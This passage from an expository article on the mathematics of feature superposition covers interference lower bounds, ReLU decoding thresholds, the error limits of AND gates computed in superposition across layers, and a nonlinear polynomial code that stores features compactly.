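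Their lower bound, like the earlier proof that some read-off has an error of about 1/√d, relies on the low rank of the table of read-offs. If d is small, every large group of features contains a pair with noticeable interference. By Turán's theorem in graph theory, some feature then receives such interference from at least 2s others. At least s of these push its read-off in the same direction, and making them true together causes a large error. Garg and colleagues extend the bound to true/false features read by a threshold, so adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help much.

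Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find a similar contrast for the ReLU decoder of the 2022 toy models. For suitable feature vectors, the decoder identifies the true features with high probability when their number is random and averages up to order d/log m. If the decoder must succeed on every input, their guarantee for normally distributed vectors covers only up to about √(d/log m) true features. Equiangular tight frames, sets of vectors whose dot products are all equally small, raise this number to about √d.

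### Further layers and other codes

The new thresholds apply only when s grows with m, so they don't cover a fixed number of true features, such as the three in many of the earlier examples. They also apply only when the stored vector contains no features besides those the gates read. If it contains other, independent features, their interference raises every threshold in proportion to the total number of true features. For instance, if the gates read 20 of 80 true features, they need four times as many dimensions.

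The analysis covers a single layer of gates. With 20 true features, 190 ANDs are true, and a second layer would have to read them from another stored vector. If that vector must hold the outputs of all 500 billion gates, Li and colleagues' formula for a vanishing expected error count gives about 21,300 dimensions, several times the width of the input. A circuit that keeps only selected ANDs would have fewer to store. For deeper circuits, Li and colleagues add up the error probabilities of all the gates to prove that a certain width is sufficient. They leave open the exact threshold for reliability, which is hard to find because errors in the first layer occur together and affect the second layer's inputs.

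It is also unknown whether better gates could be reliable below 3,180 dimensions. For the expected count, Li and colleagues rule out any improvement to first order, even if each gate adjusts its weights and bias to its own two feature vectors. For reliability, they rule out improvement only when all gates share the same weights and bias, though these may depend on the read-offs for the current input. A gate might do better, for example, by correcting for the overlap between its own two feature vectors. Bounding each gate's error probability can't settle the question, because the expected number of errors can be huge even when nearly every input has none.

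Li and colleagues give a nonlinear code that stores the features in only 2s numbers, or 40 in the example, instead of as a sum of random vectors. Number the features from 1 to m, and let p(y) be the product of (y − l)² over all true features l. This polynomial is 0 at every true feature's number and at least 1 at every false one's. The AND of features i and j is therefore true exactly when p(i) + p(j) is below 1/2, which one threshold unit can determine from the stored coefficients. But with feature numbers up to a million, a coefficient can be as large as 10²⁴⁰, and the unit has to detect a difference of 1. The growth rate of s·log m thus depends on storing the features linearly along random directions, and is not a minimum for every encoding.
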